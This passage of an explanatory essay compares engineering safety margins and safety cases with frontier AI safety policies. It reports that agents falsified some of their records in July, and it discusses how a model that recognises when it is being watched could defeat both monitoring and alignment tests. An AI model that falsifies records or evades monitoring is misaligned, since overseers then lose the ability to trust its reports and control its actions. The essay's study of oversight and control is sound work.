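Engineers also build in more capacity than their calculations require, to protect against effects they haven't identified. An airliner's structure must generally carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. American rules also require designers to show that the aircraft will be free of flutter up to 15% above its design dive speed, where the air pushes 32% harder. Test pilots don't fly that fast, so engineers rely on calculation and extrapolation from tests for speeds beyond the fastest test dive.

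How long a margin lasts depends on how quickly the neglected effect grows. In the example from the first section, a neglected load starts at 1% of the main load, and that percentage grows with the square of the scale. With a margin of 1.5, the structure fails at about seven times the original scale. Doubling the margin to 3 only raises that to about 14 times.

A margin also has to be in the variable that matters. Tacoma's strength against a steady wind did not protect it from flutter, and T2's thick steel vessel gave its workers only a few extra seconds. The B Reactor's spare channels did help, because extra fuel can compensate for almost anything that absorbs neutrons, even if the designers hadn't anticipated it.

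AI developers try to build in margin by acting before a model becomes dangerous. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies. For abilities such as automating cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's policy sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may need extra safeguards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that the company's evaluations should give researchers enough warning to develop protections before a model reaches a critical level.

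Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, expressed the margin as a number. The company planned to evaluate a model each time its effective training computation had grown fourfold, and to design the tests so that a model that passed would need at least a sixfold increase to become dangerous. In theory, this left a factor of 1.5 to spare at the next test. But nobody knew how much more capable a sixfold increase would make a model. A margin in training computation also doesn't cover the capability users can add after training by giving a model better tools or more time to reason.

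Using several safeguards provides another kind of margin, because one can fail without causing harm. OpenAI describes four layers, which include monitoring and restricted environments. If each layer missed one dangerous action in ten, and the layers failed independently, only one action in 10,000 would get past all four. But if a single weakness disabled all four layers 1% of the time, about one in 100 would get through. Engineers call such a weakness a *common cause*. In AI, it might be a model's ability to recognise when it is being watched, which could undermine both the monitoring and the tests of its alignment.

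Developers can also avoid the new regime. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants stay within set limits of pressure, temperature and flow, which simple independent devices enforce without anyone having to monitor every detail of the core. OpenAI set a similar limit when it decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This limit is easier to check than a claim about the model's goals, but OpenAI has to lift it, at least in part, when customers need the model to use the internet.

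### Putting the argument in writing

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers often have to explain to a regulator why they think a system is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument includes the limits on the system's use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise defines a safety case as a case for deploying a system "in a given context".

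Aviation shows why test results alone are not enough to establish safety. The most serious failures of an aircraft system should happen less than once in a billion flying hours. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly that many. So engineers have to combine tests with knowledge of how the system works, and a safety case should show each step of that reasoning.

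Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating what someone has measured from the more useful claim they draw from it, and writing down every doubt, or *defeater*, about the link between the two. The developer must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. T2 had measured no violent heating in about 110 small batches, and claimed from this that the process would be safe in a large reactor. Two obvious defeaters were that a flask cools itself and that nobody had heated the mixture above 380°F. A reviewer who asked for a written answer to either could have exposed the danger without knowing about the second reaction.

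The format doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks of the right doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say that accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that left something out, never from a failure to check that the systems met those requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its designers failed to deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is close to saying that each model generation may enter a new regime.

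IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes the proposed review. Several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would read the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for the training would be judged partly on its safety. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also keep records that agents could not alter, which matters because agents falsified some of their records in July.

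Starting with training is sensible because the July attack happened during internal testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers publicly released models but only some risks from internal ones. The new guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

A more serious weakness is that all the proposed vetoes belong to OpenAI's own managers. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases, but the further checks it described were an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional safety engineering generally requires more independent reviewers for systems that could do more harm. In many industries a regulator makes the final decision.

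Outsiders need the power to insist that their advice be followed, as well as access to the work. Managers at T2 and Morton were free to disregard the safety advice they received. Even that power may not be enough, since Babcock had it at Oak Ridge and didn't use it. OpenAI's four outside assessors will face similar pressures if their access depends on the company's cooperation.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, TheZvi doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a huge improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. Shared standards could make companies' safety cases easier to compare, although a body founded by the companies would not be independent of them.

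### Whether theory has to come first

Critics doubt that AI developers can copy much more than the outward form of these methods. Traditional safety engineers can trace how faults lead to accidents. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from a dangerous event and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. McDermid and colleagues know of no one who has proposed a similar scientific basis for the safety of general-purpose AI. Without one, a safety case may be a well-organised collection of test results that provides little evidence about the next model.

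Engineers had less theory to rely on than this criticism suggests. Dunn measured the damping of a model of Tacoma's deck in 1941, thirty years before engineers could calculate it reliably. Wright's theory of wind-tunnel slots didn't cover the speeds at which the slots turned out to be most valuable. The F-1's engineers never had a theory that could predict which injector would be stable, so they tried one after another. Even the methods used to check aircraft software are "quite elementary", according to Bloomfield and Rushby, and consist mainly of careful reading and testing. AI developers can therefore test in stages and provoke failures without waiting for a complete theory.

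But these engineers did know what failure looked like and could measure it directly, as a growing twist in a bridge deck or a pressure wave in a rocket engine. They also had good reason to think the effect in the test was the one they would meet in service, and neither the deck nor the engine could tell that it was being tested.

AI developers have much of this knowledge for containment. They can define a breach, provoke one and check that a repair works, so they can borrow the engineering methods with few changes. They have far less of it for alignment, because a model's good behaviour in a test can have more than one explanation. Some safety cases therefore try not to rely on a model's aims. McDermid and colleagues describe one scheme in which a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that existing controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even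 though it could cause one.

Inability is the easiest of these to support. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This is much stronger than an argument that such an explosion is improbable, and it holds as long as the design stays the same. A developer who argues that a model lacks some dangerous ability has to test for that ability again in each more capable successor, and rely on controls or trustworthiness once a successor has it.
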